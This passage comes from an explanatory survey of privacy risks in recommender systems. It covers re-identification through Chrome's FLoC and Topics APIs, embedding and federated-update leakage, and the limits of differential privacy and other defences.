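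FLoC did better at hiding personal traits. Berke and Calacci found that browsing differed significantly between racial and income groups, but that FLoC's cohorts did not concentrate people by race or income more than chance would. They used Google's own test for sensitive cohorts and caution that it may miss some of the risk. Google cancelled FLoC at the start of 2022 with little explanation and proposed the Topics API in its place.

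### One topic a week for each site

With Topics, Chrome sorted the sites a person visited into subjects from a fixed list, based on each site's name. The list grew from 349 subjects to 469. At the end of each week, Chrome kept the person's top five subjects, adding random ones if there were fewer than five.

When a site requested a person's interests, Chrome randomly picked one of their five topics from the previous week. In 5% of cases it picked from the whole list of topics instead, so that people could plausibly attribute an embarrassing topic to chance. A site received the same topic however often it made the request that week, but Chrome drew separately for each site. Chrome also shared its picks from the two weeks before, so a site's first request could return up to three topics.

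An advertising company could receive a genuine topic only if its code had run on a site about that subject that the person had visited in the past three weeks, so companies with code on many sites could see the most. Google left subjects such as religion and politics off the list, but Beugin and McDaniel (2024) point out in *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* that harmless subjects can correlate with sensitive ones. Advertisers complained that topics such as "News" were too general to be useful, so Google changed the ranking to favour subjects more valuable for advertising. As in the linear model of groceries and restaurants, making the output more useful probably made it more revealing, since fewer people share a specific interest.

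The random topics gave people only weak deniability. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million have a particular subject in their top five. In a given week, Chrome would report it to a site for about 190 of them, and by chance for about 107 of the other 999,000. When a site saw the topic, there would therefore be a 64% chance that it was genuine. If the site saw it again for the same person a few weeks later, and the person's interests were stable, the chance would be over 99%.

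### Matching people across two sites

Two sites can try to recognise a shared visitor by comparing the topics each has collected. If both see the same person in a given week, the two topics agree about 18% of the time, because both must be genuine rather than random (0.95²) and both must be the same one of the person's five topics (1/5). Different people's topics usually agree less often, so the true match tends to stand out as the weeks pass.

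*Measuring Re-identification Risk* (Carey, Dick and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Google researchers, simulated this on the browsing histories of 10 million people. The simulation tried to find each of 10,000 random visitors to one site among all 10 million on the other. The best of three methods, a neural network, succeeded less than 3% of the time after eight rounds. The data covered only four weeks, so each seven-day round started three days after the previous one started, and the simulation included only people who appeared in every round.

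They also estimated the mutual information between what the two sites saw at about 1.09 bits a round, or 8.7 bits after eight rounds. Picking one person out of 10 million takes 23.3 bits, so most people were not identified. But the 3% who were would amount to 300,000 people out of 10 million, and a blind guess would be right one time in 10 million.

Outsiders could not check these results because the browsing data belonged to Google. Beugin and McDaniel repeated the test with public records from 1,207 German volunteers, who had shared five weeks of browsing in 2018. Each week, at least 93% of the volunteers had a set of top five topics that was unique within the group, and at least 47% kept three or more of their five topics from one week to the next. The chance of matching a person across two sites was 2% after one observation, 3% after two and 4% after three. These are revised figures because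 a Google engineer found a bug in the original simulation.

*On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (Jha, Leonardi and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, but with simulated people. It used the browsing histories of 268 volunteers to build audiences of 1,000 artificial people. In one version, each artificial person took their interest in each topic from one of two real people. The simulated attacker ignored every topic that a site had seen only once. The chance that a given topic would turn up twice by accident within 30 weeks is less than one in 100,000, so the remaining topics were almost all genuine. By looking for identical profiles, two sites correctly matched up to 15–17% of people after 25 to 30 weeks, and matched fewer than 0.2% to the wrong person. Without the filter, the share of people matched never reached 2%.

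| Study | People to search | Time observed | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues | 10 million | 8 overlapping weeks | Under 3% |
| Beugin and McDaniel | 1,207 | 1, 2 and 3 observations | 2%, 3% and 4% |
| Jha and colleagues | 1,000 | 25 to 30 weeks | Up to 15–17% |

Dick, Epasto and colleagues (*Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs*, 2025) write that published estimates of re-identification risk sometimes differ by orders of magnitude, mainly because the sizes of the datasets do. Finding someone among 1,000 people is much easier than finding them among 10 million. The smaller studies are still relevant because a site can narrow its search to people with the same browser, operating system and time zone. To let outsiders test the system at a realistic scale, Dick and colleagues published artificial data modelled on the topics of more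 than 100 million Chrome users.

The attack by Jha and colleagues would be slow, since a person would have to visit both sites regularly for about six months. They calculate that deleting a site's own cookies every ten weeks would keep the success rate below 2%. The random topics also gave some protection despite their filter, which had to discard genuine interests that appeared only once. Among the more varied artificial users, 8% shared a profile with someone else when Chrome added random topics, compared with 2% when it did not.

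### Why Google dropped Topics

Topics reached Chrome users in 2023, but the makers of Safari, Firefox and Brave declined to adopt it, citing privacy concerns. Using Chrome's public statistics, Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026) found in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* that use of Topics never rose above 14% of page loads and began to decline after mid-2024, when Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. Advertisers could then keep tracking people as before, and had little reason to adopt a less precise system.

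*Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced in October 2025 that Google would retire Topics along with most of the project, citing "low levels of adoption" and companies' feedback about its expected value. Google deprecated Topics in January 2026 and planned to remove it completely in August.

The re-identification studies did not lead Google to drop Topics. A third-party cookie identifies the same browser on every site with certainty, so a 3% chance of a match under Topics was a large improvement for people who would otherwise have accepted cookies, but an extra risk for people who already blocked them.

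### Embeddings of films and books

Recommenders represent items and people as lists of numbers called *embeddings*, with similar lists for similar things. Companies often share them with outside service providers. People can't read embeddings, so they look safer than the text or records they were made from.

Beková and Alves tested how well an attacker could tell which film or book an embedding stood for. They considered a service that runs its items' titles and descriptions through a public language model and shares only the resulting numbers. The attacker runs titles or descriptions collected elsewhere through the same model, then ranks them by cosine similarity to each shared embedding. This requires no training, but the attacker must know which model the service used. In preliminary tests, Beková and Alves could identify the right one from a small set of models.

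They report the *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct item. A score of 1 means the correct item always came first, and 0.5 means it typically came about second. The table gives results for one of their six language models, with 5,000 films or books to choose from. A random ranking would score about 0.002.

| What the attacker had | Service used title and description | Service used description only | Service used obscured description |
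|---|---|---|---|
| Film titles | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Film descriptions | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Book titles | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Book descriptions | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The attacker's descriptions came from a language model, so the attack didn't depend on finding the same text. In the last column, the service's descriptions kept the general plot but left out titles, names and other direct identifiers, which defeated most attackers who had only film titles. Attackers with descriptions still did far better than chance, because a plot can identify a film without naming anyone in it.

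Identifying the items can expose the people who rated them. Suppose a company shares its customers' ratings with the names removed and each film replaced by its embedding. An attacker knows from public reviews that Ben gave one film five stars and another two stars. For each customer, the attacker finds the five-star film most similar to Ben's five-star film and the two-star film most similar to his two-star film, then adds the two similarities. A customer with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 is a much better match than one with 0.4 and 0.3. If the best match is Ben, the attacker can look up everything else he rated.

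In the tests on film ratings, the attacker's ranking of the right person improved quickly as the attacker knew more of that person's ratings. Obscuring the descriptions substantially reduced this risk only when the attacker knew just the film titles. Obscuring them also made rating predictions less accurate and made the recommender's ranking of films match people's real preferences less well.

### Model updates from a phone

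*Federated recommendation* keeps each person's records on their own device. A server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone works out how the model should change to fit its owner's records better. The phone sends back only these changes, called updates. The server combines the updates to improve the model, then repeats the process.

In a simple version based on matrix factorisation, the phone keeps the person's own list of numbers, p, while the server holds the numbers q for every item. If the person gave an item the rating r, the phone sends the update

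g = (r − p·q) × p

Here p·q is the rating the model predicted, so the update is the model's error multiplied by the person's numbers. (The phone also multiplies this by a step size, which the server knows.) An item the person hasn't rated has no error to correct, so its update is zero. The server can therefore tell which items a person rated by which updates aren't zero.

It can often work out the ratings too. Suppose film A has the numbers (2, 2) and film B has (3, 2). The server receives the update (2, 1) for film A, (−1, −0.5) for film B and zero for everything else. Both updates are multiples of p, so p must be s × (2, 1) for some unknown number s. Putting this into the formula gives

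rating of A = 1/s + 6s

rating of B = 8s − 0.5/s

Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5. For any positive s, the rating of A is at least 4.9, so it must be 5, and s must be 1/2 or 1/3. If s were 1/3, the rating of B would be about 1.17, so s must be 1/2 and the person gave film B three stars. The server can also calculate that p is (1, 0.5) and predict the person's opinion of every other film.

A shop that records purchases instead of ratings must also train its model on things people didn't buy, so each phone adds a random sample of these to its update. With the usual training method, the purchases can still be picked out. The update for a purchase is a positive multiple of p and the update for an unbought item is a negative one, so the updates form two groups that point in opposite directions. If the phone samples several unbought items for each purchase, the smaller group contains the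 purchases.

He and colleagues warn in their survey that the updates shared by federated recommenders may reveal whether particular data was used in training. The calculation above shows what a single update contains, but a real service would be harder to attack. A phone may take many training steps before it sends anything, and the server may receive only the total from many phones. Real models are also more complicated, although Mo and colleagues were able to infer private attributes from neural networks' updates using random forests.

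### Detail, randomness and repetition

In all of these attacks, the attacker knew the procedure that had produced the shared numbers, and so could run it on public descriptions, solve its equations or calculate how often it would produce a given topic. The designs differed in how much they released, how often they released it, and how much of it was random.

| What is shared | Detail | Randomness | How often |
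|---|---|---|---|
| FLoC cohort | One of 33,872 numbers | None, and every site saw the same number | Weekly |
| Topic | One of 469 subjects | Separate draw for each site, 5% from the whole list | Weekly |
| Item embedding | 384 or 768 numbers | None | Once is enough for the attack |
| Federated update | A list of numbers for each rated item | None in the simple version | Every round of training |

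Coarse output did not protect people for long when every site received the same value. In Berke and Calacci's data, 95% of the sequences of cohort numbers were unique after four weeks, whereas Beugin and McDaniel could match only 4% of a much smaller group from three observations of topics. Most of that difference is probably because Chrome draws a topic separately for each site. If Chrome had given every site the same topic, two sites' records of a person would have agreed every week. With separate draws they agreed about 18% of the time, and removing the 5% of random topics would have raised this only to 20%.

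Someone who sends the same grocery recommendations to a takeout company and a pharmacy is in the position of a FLoC user, because the two companies could link the accounts by matching the lists, even if the person signed up under different names. A ranked list of ten products can carry far more information than the roughly 9 bits in a topic, so a single list might be enough to link them.

Sending each company a different random selection would make linking harder but not impossible. Carey and colleagues simulated a music service that put a few random songs from each listener's history into one database and a separate random few into another. With four songs per person in each database, they could match about 1% of roughly a million listeners.

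## Protections that limit what a recommendation reveals

Chrome's random topics gave people some protection, but estimates of how much depended on the attack each study tried and the number of people in its data. *Differential privacy* sets a limit that holds for every attacker, even one who knows exactly how the system works. A differentially private system makes some of its choices at random, so no single change to the data makes any result much more or less likely.

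### A limit on every attacker

Antonova, Laro and colleagues (2025), in *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities*, give the standard definition. Let M be a system that makes random choices, let D₁ and D₂ be any two datasets that differ in one person's records, and let S be any set of results. The system satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 a person's records can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.1, and at ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.7. The δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and it is zero in the calculations below.

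In a given week, Chrome reported a topic to a site with a probability of about 19% if it was one of the person's top five and about 0.011% if it wasn't. The first probability is about 1,800 times the second, or e^7.5 times. Leaving aside the rule about which companies could receive a topic, ε was therefore about 7.5 for each site and week.

By Bayes' rule, ε limits what an observer can conclude from a result. Seeing the result multiplies the observer's odds that a person has a trait by how much likelier the result is for people with the trait than for people without it. If the system protects each person's whole record, that factor is at most e^ε. Suppose 10% of a grocer's customers have a health condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. At ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, or a 23% chance.

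| ε | Highest chance an observer can reach, starting from 10% | Most members an attack can find if it wrongly flags 1% of non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 69.1% | 20.1% |
| 7.5 | 99.5% | No limit |

The last column applies a rule from the survey by He and colleagues. Under that rule, the share of members an attack finds can't exceed e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags, plus δ. The attack that compared a person's list with a stranger's found 99.8% of members on one system while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. That result would be impossible on a system with ε below 4.6.

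These limits depend on what counts as one change. In the table, replacing a person's records counts as one change. Antonova and colleagues count adding or removing someone's records, so replacing them takes two changes, and the limit at ε = 1 rises from 23% to 45%. The limit also rises to 45% if two people's records reflect the trait, for example when both partners' shopping shows that they are expecting a baby.

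Many systems protect much less than a whole record. If a grocer protects each purchase at ε = 1, changing ten purchases can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Protecting each purchase hides whether a customer bought a particular carton of milk, but it doesn't hide lactose intolerance, which affects everything the customer buys from the dairy aisle.

### Why a protected list is barely personal

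Protecting a person's whole record conflicts with the purpose of a recommendation. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 products, each the perfect recommendation for somebody, and protects whole records at ε = 1. For any customer, say Ana, the chances of being shown each product add up to 1. The person for whom a product is perfect can be at most 2.72 times as likely as Ana to be shown it. Added up over all the products, these people's chances of getting their perfect recommendation come to at most 2.72, so their average chance is less than three in 10,000.

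*Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (2017) states that if a system releases everyone's predicted preferences and protects each person's whole record, its predictions for a person can't depend strongly on that person's own preferences.

The conflict is milder when there are fewer products to recommend. The grocer who recommends oat milk or cheese, and swaps the two for a random 10% of customers, satisfies ε = 2.2, because a customer is nine times as likely to get the matching product as the other one. To reach ε = 1, the grocer would have to give 26.9% of customers the wrong product. An observer could then guess lactose intolerance correctly 66% of the time, compared with 85% from the basket.

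A recommender can do better by making small mistakes more often than large ones. A common method adds random noise to the score of every item and recommends the item with the highest noisy score. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that one person's records could make to any score. For two items, the probability of choosing the worse one is

½ × e^(−ε × gap / 2Δ)

where the gap is the difference between their true scores and Δ is that biggest change. Suppose a site predicts that a person would give one film 4.5 stars and another 2.5, and that the person's records could move either prediction by up to 4 stars. At ε = 1, the site recommends the worse film 39% of the time.

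Items differ in how much one person can affect their scores, so adding the same noise to all of them seems wasteful. Antonova and colleagues tested methods that exploit this difference and found that each can do worse than choosing at random. One method penalises items whose scores one person can change a lot. That works when the best items have stable scores, but in three public datasets of real behaviour, the items that suited people best often had the most changeable scores. A modified method that favours items with changeable scores did best on all three datasets.

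### Friend suggestions that protect each link

In *Personalized Social Recommendations*, Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011) proved a limit on the accuracy of systems that suggest friends or products based on the links in a social network. They protected one link at a time, but in their experiments they left out the recipient's own links, which the recipient already knows. Suggestions could therefore depend freely on who the recipient's friends were.

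Accuracy here means the average usefulness of the suggestions divided by the usefulness of the best possible one. If usefulness is the number of friends a candidate shares with the user, and the best candidate shares ten while the suggested ones share four on average, the accuracy is 0.4.

The proof starts from the fact that most people in a large network are poor suggestions for any one member. A system that usually suggests a good candidate must give some stranger a tiny chance. But a few new links, between that stranger and the member's friends, would turn the stranger into the best candidate, and the system would then have to suggest them more often than anyone else. Each new link can multiply the stranger's chance by at most e^ε, so t links can multiply it by at most e^(εt). If that isn't enough, the system couldn't have been so accurate to begin with. The result is

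accuracy ≤ 1 − c(n − k) / (n − k + (k + 1)e^(εt))

Here n is the number of people in the network and k is the number of good candidates, those more than 1 − c times as useful as the best one. In an example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues with 400 million people, 100 good candidates, c = 0.99, t = 150 and ε = 0.1, no system can guarantee an accuracy above 0.46. Because ε and t appear only as a product, the same limit applies at ε = 1 to a member for whom 15 new links would be enough (t = 15).

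They also measured accuracy on two public networks: 7,115 Wikipedia users who had voted or stood in elections for administrators, and a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts. The system they tested picks people to recommend at random, with better odds for those who share more friends with the member.

| Network and ε | What the tested system achieved | What they proved for any system with this protection |
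|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 0.5 | Accuracy below 0.1 for 60% of people | Below 0.4 for at least 50% |
| Wikipedia, 1 | Below 0.1 for 45% | Below 0.4 for at least 30% |
| Twitter, 1 | Below 0.01 for 98% | Below 0.03 for 95% |
| Twitter, 3 | Below 0.1 for more than 95% | Below 0.3 for 79% |

The least connected people, who would benefit most from good suggestions, got the worst ones. This happens because the method picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(ε × score), where the score is the number of shared friends divided by the most that one link can change that number. Suppose that ε and this maximum change are both 1, and that a Twitter user shares friends with only one candidate. If they share five friends, the system suggests that candidate 0.15% of the time, because each of nearly 100,000 strangers also has a small chance of being picked. The figure rises to 19% with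 ten shared friends and 97% with fifteen.

### Learning from a crowd

Friend suggestions are hard to protect because each one depends on a few links, while a film recommender uses ratings from far more people. If 10,000 people have rated a film from one to five, one of them can change the average by at most 0.0004 stars, and at ε = 1, noise of about that size is enough to hide any single rating. If only five people have rated it, the noise has to be about 0.8 stars.

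As Machanavajjhala and colleagues note, McSherry and Mironov adapted the leading methods from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (2009). They added noise to the statistics about films that the system learns from all its users, such as average ratings and how the ratings of two films vary together. The system then combined these noisy statistics with each person's own unaltered ratings to make personal predictions. The noise made the predictions only slightly less accurate.

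The same approach would weaken the attack that inferred purchases from related-items lists, but it would make recommendations for unusual items worse. In the bookshop with 1,000 customers, Ben's purchase of the epilepsy guide raised its covariance with each of his other books by about 0.001. Hiding that change at ε = 1 takes noise of at least the same size. Two bestsellers might have a covariance of 0.06, so the shop could still tell that they go together. But the guide's covariance with the beekeeping manual was only −0.0002 before the sale, so the noise would hide it. The shop would lose most of what it knew about the obscure books, which were the ones that exposed Ben.

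Gilbert, Liu and Yu (2015) proved in *On Differentially Private Online Collaborative Recommendation Systems* that a recommender which learns from its users' opinions can't keep privacy loss (ε) below a certain level unless its recommendations are trivial. Once privacy loss reaches that level, recommendations can improve with little further loss.

### A guarantee that leaves out the person's own list

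The guarantee that suits this design is *joint differential privacy*. *Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021) credits the definition to a 2014 paper by Kearns and colleagues. A system produces one output for each user. For any user i, with any two possible records dᵢ and dᵢ′, and whatever records D₋ᵢ everyone else has,

Pr[M₋ᵢ(dᵢ, D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋ᵢ(dᵢ′, D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ

M₋ᵢ is the set of outputs that everyone except user i receives. If Ana is user i, her record can affect her own list without limit, but it can hardly affect anyone else's. The survey *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) describes a recommender built this way. It uses everyone's ratings to compute protected numbers for each item, then combines these with each person's ratings to compute that person's own numbers.

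Joint differential privacy protects against many of the attacks that use other people's recommendations. It covers the lists of all the other users together, so it still protects Ben if thousands of his fellow customers pass their grocery recommendations to the takeout company. It also holds whatever the other records contain, even if some come from fake accounts that copy Ben's purchases. The protection weakens with each update, though, because the ε values add up. Thirty daily updates at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 3, enough to raise an observer's confidence in a guess about Ben from 10% to 69%.

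Joint differential privacy gives Ana no protection once she shares her own list. If the grocer recommends oat milk or cheese based only on each customer's own purchases, with no random swaps, the system satisfies joint differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest possible level. Yet Ana's recommendation still reveals as much about lactose intolerance as her basket does. The guarantee assumes that only Ana sees her list, but under the sharing proposal she gives it to someone else.

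### Adding noise to the person's own record

To protect a recommendation list that someone will share, a service has to add noise to whatever it takes from that person's record. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, describe adding noise to the data before training, to the training itself, or to the finished lists. When the noise is added to the lists, each new list uses up more of the privacy budget, so a service that answers many requests may need so much noise that the lists become useless.

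People don't need to trust the service if they add noise to their data before sharing it. *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines* (2012) explains that people can keep their records on their own devices and send only a randomised version. A service that never sees Ana's real record can't reveal more about it than the randomised version does, whatever recommendations it makes and whoever receives them.

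Parsarad and Wagner tested four kinds of recommender with noise added either to the data or during training, using film ratings from MovieLens and business reviews from Yelp. The training method limits how far any one interaction can change the model, averages the changes over a batch of interactions, and adds random noise to the average. With this method, a neural network called NCF lost less than 10% of its ranking quality at ε of about 1. Two recommenders based on matrix factorisation lost more, and a variational autoencoder lost the most.

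The protection for NCF covers one interaction at a time, and the average MovieLens user in the test had 138. An ε of 1 per interaction therefore puts no useful limit on what the model reveals about an average user's whole record. The noise also made NCF recommend a much smaller range of items, and people with unusual tastes got the least accurate lists. Part of NCF's accuracy at ε = 1 may have come from moving towards a list of the most popular items, which can match what many people go on to choose without revealing anything about any of them.

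Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, tested how well adding noise to people's film ratings hides their gender. They replaced some of each person's ratings with random ratings of films the person hadn't rated. The attacker was a neural network that tried to infer gender from the altered ratings. It was trained on other users' altered ratings, and the researchers chose its settings separately for each level of noise so that it could adapt to the defence. The table below shows the results for MovieLens. Random guessing would score 50% on the measure in the last column.

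| Stated ε | Average error in predicted ratings | Increase in error | Gender inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.686 stars | | 74.3% |
| 3 | 0.699 | 1.9% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.703 | 2.5% | 73.9% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 5.2% | 72.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.757 | 10.4% | 71.8% |

The strongest setting made predictions 10% worse and reduced the attack's success by only 2.5 percentage points. One reason is that it protects each rating separately, while gender can be inferred from the whole pattern of ratings. Another is that the stated ε is too low. Müllner and colleagues kept each rating with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), or 52.5% at ε = 0.1. That formula gives ε-differential privacy for a question with two possible answers, but a rating could be for any of 3,706 films. If a person has rated 100 films, a film they rated has a 52.5% chance of appearing in their altered record, while a film they never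 rated has about a 1.3% chance. By the standard definition, ε for one rating is therefore at least 3.7.

Antonova and colleagues give the correct formula for a choice among k answers, in which the system keeps the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). With 3,706 films and ε = 0.1, it would keep about one rating in 3,350, leaving almost no true ratings to base recommendations on.

Müllner and colleagues had more success by choosing which ratings to alter. They ranked each person's films by how typical they were of the person's gender and applied the noise only to the most typical 70%. At the stated ε of 0.1, the attack did worse than when they applied noise to everything, and predictions were no less accurate than when they protected a random 70%. Replacing typical films with random ones made people's records look neutral. The remaining 30% mostly went against the stereotype, so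 altering them as well undid some of that effect.

The unaltered ratings have no formal protection, and the method is not designed to hide traits other than gender. The service must also know every user's gender to choose which ratings to alter. The attacker saw the altered ratings rather than recommendations made from them, so an attacker with only a list of recommendations might be less successful.

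*Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a proof of concept for private requests to a film recommender. A device sends a randomised request, the server returns several suggestions, and the device picks the best one using information it has not shared. Sharing all the suggestions would reveal no more than the randomised request did, but sharing the device's final choice would reveal more.

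### Replacing some of the items

Other protections come with no such guarantee, so the evidence for them depends on which attacks researchers tried. *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* tests a defence against click guessing that replaces some of the items on a person's list. On Zhihu, replacing a random 20% of the items kept about 80% of the recommendations' accuracy and cut the attack's success by about 40%. Accuracy here is the share of shown items that the person clicks, so replacing a fifth of them with unrelated ones should lose about a fifth of the clicks.

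The researchers found that replacing the recommended items most like the person's past clicks weakened the attack more than replacing the least similar ones, but also made the recommendations less accurate. Replacements drawn at random from the whole site hid more than popular items did. Replacements that were popular among the current batch of users reduced accuracy the least.

The attacking network had trained only on unaltered lists, so the test didn't cover an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker could alter the training lists in the same way and learn to ignore items that don't fit with the rest. An attacker with several lists could do better still if the service drew new random items each time, because the genuine items would recur and the random ones almost never would.

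The defence also does not satisfy differential privacy at any ε. Differential privacy requires that any list one person might receive is also possible for everyone else. When the service replaces two items out of ten, the other eight are always the recommender's real choices, so someone whose recommendations have nothing in common with Ana's could never receive a list that she might receive.

A similar defence against membership inference gives new customers a random selection from a larger pool of popular items, so that their lists look less alike. He and colleagues doubt that it would work well on a modern service, which can personalise recommendations even for people whose data it hasn't used.

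### Training a recommender to hide a trait

Feng and colleagues tried to remove one chosen trait from the numbers a recommender stores for each person. Their method, RAID, first trains the recommender normally, then continues training with a penalty that pulls the numbers for each group, such as men and women, towards a common pattern. If the patterns matched exactly, no classifier could tell the groups apart.

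Suppose one stored number measures interest in action films, and it averages 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. If 72% of users are men and the two groups have the same spread, the common pattern averages 0.49. Moving both groups to that pattern lowers men's numbers by 0.11 and raises women's by 0.29. The larger group moves less, which limits the damage to recommendations. Each person also keeps their place within their group, so the women who like action films most still stand out from other women. A further term in the calculation stops the common pattern from shrinking to a single point, which would remove the information about everyone's tastes as well as their gender.

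Feng and colleagues tested RAID on four datasets and three kinds of recommender. On MovieLens, the attacker's accuracy for gender fell from between 70% and 75% to 50%, the same as guessing. For age, in three brackets, it fell from around 60% to between 33% and 38%. Ranking quality fell by 6% on average across all the tests, compared with 59% when they added noise to the stored numbers instead. RAID did less well on the largest dataset, from Last.fm. With the recommender LightGCN, it didn't reduce ranking quality, but the attacker still inferred gender correctly 64% of the time, down from 73%.

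RAID faced a harder test than item replacement because the attacker trained on the protected numbers of up to 80% of the users and so could adapt to the defence. Feng and colleagues also tried other kinds of classifier, including decision trees, nearest neighbours and neural networks with one to four layers, and most did about as well as guessing. A few did noticeably worse, such as a support vector machine that was right about gender only 41% of the time. The way the researchers divided the data may explain this. If it doesn't, an attacker could reverse every guess and be right 59% of the time.

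An older approach trains the recommender against a simulated attacker, but this can backfire. In one test on Last.fm, it raised the real attacker's accuracy at guessing gender from 72% to 98%. Feng and colleagues describe this kind of training as unstable. According to a paper by He and colleagues, it also made recommendations up to 13% worse in a defence against membership inference and up to 10% worse in a defence against guessing social links.

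Feng and colleagues didn't test recommendation lists. If a service made its lists only from the protected numbers and fixed numbers for the items, the data-processing inequality would extend the protection to the lists. But many services also remove items that a person has already bought or watched, so the lists depend on the raw history again. A list of popular war films with several famous ones missing suggests that the person has already seen them. RAID also needs a separate penalty for each trait it hides and must be trained on some users' answers about that trait. A grocer could use it to hide gender, but to hide lactose intolerance it would first have to ask customers whether they have it.
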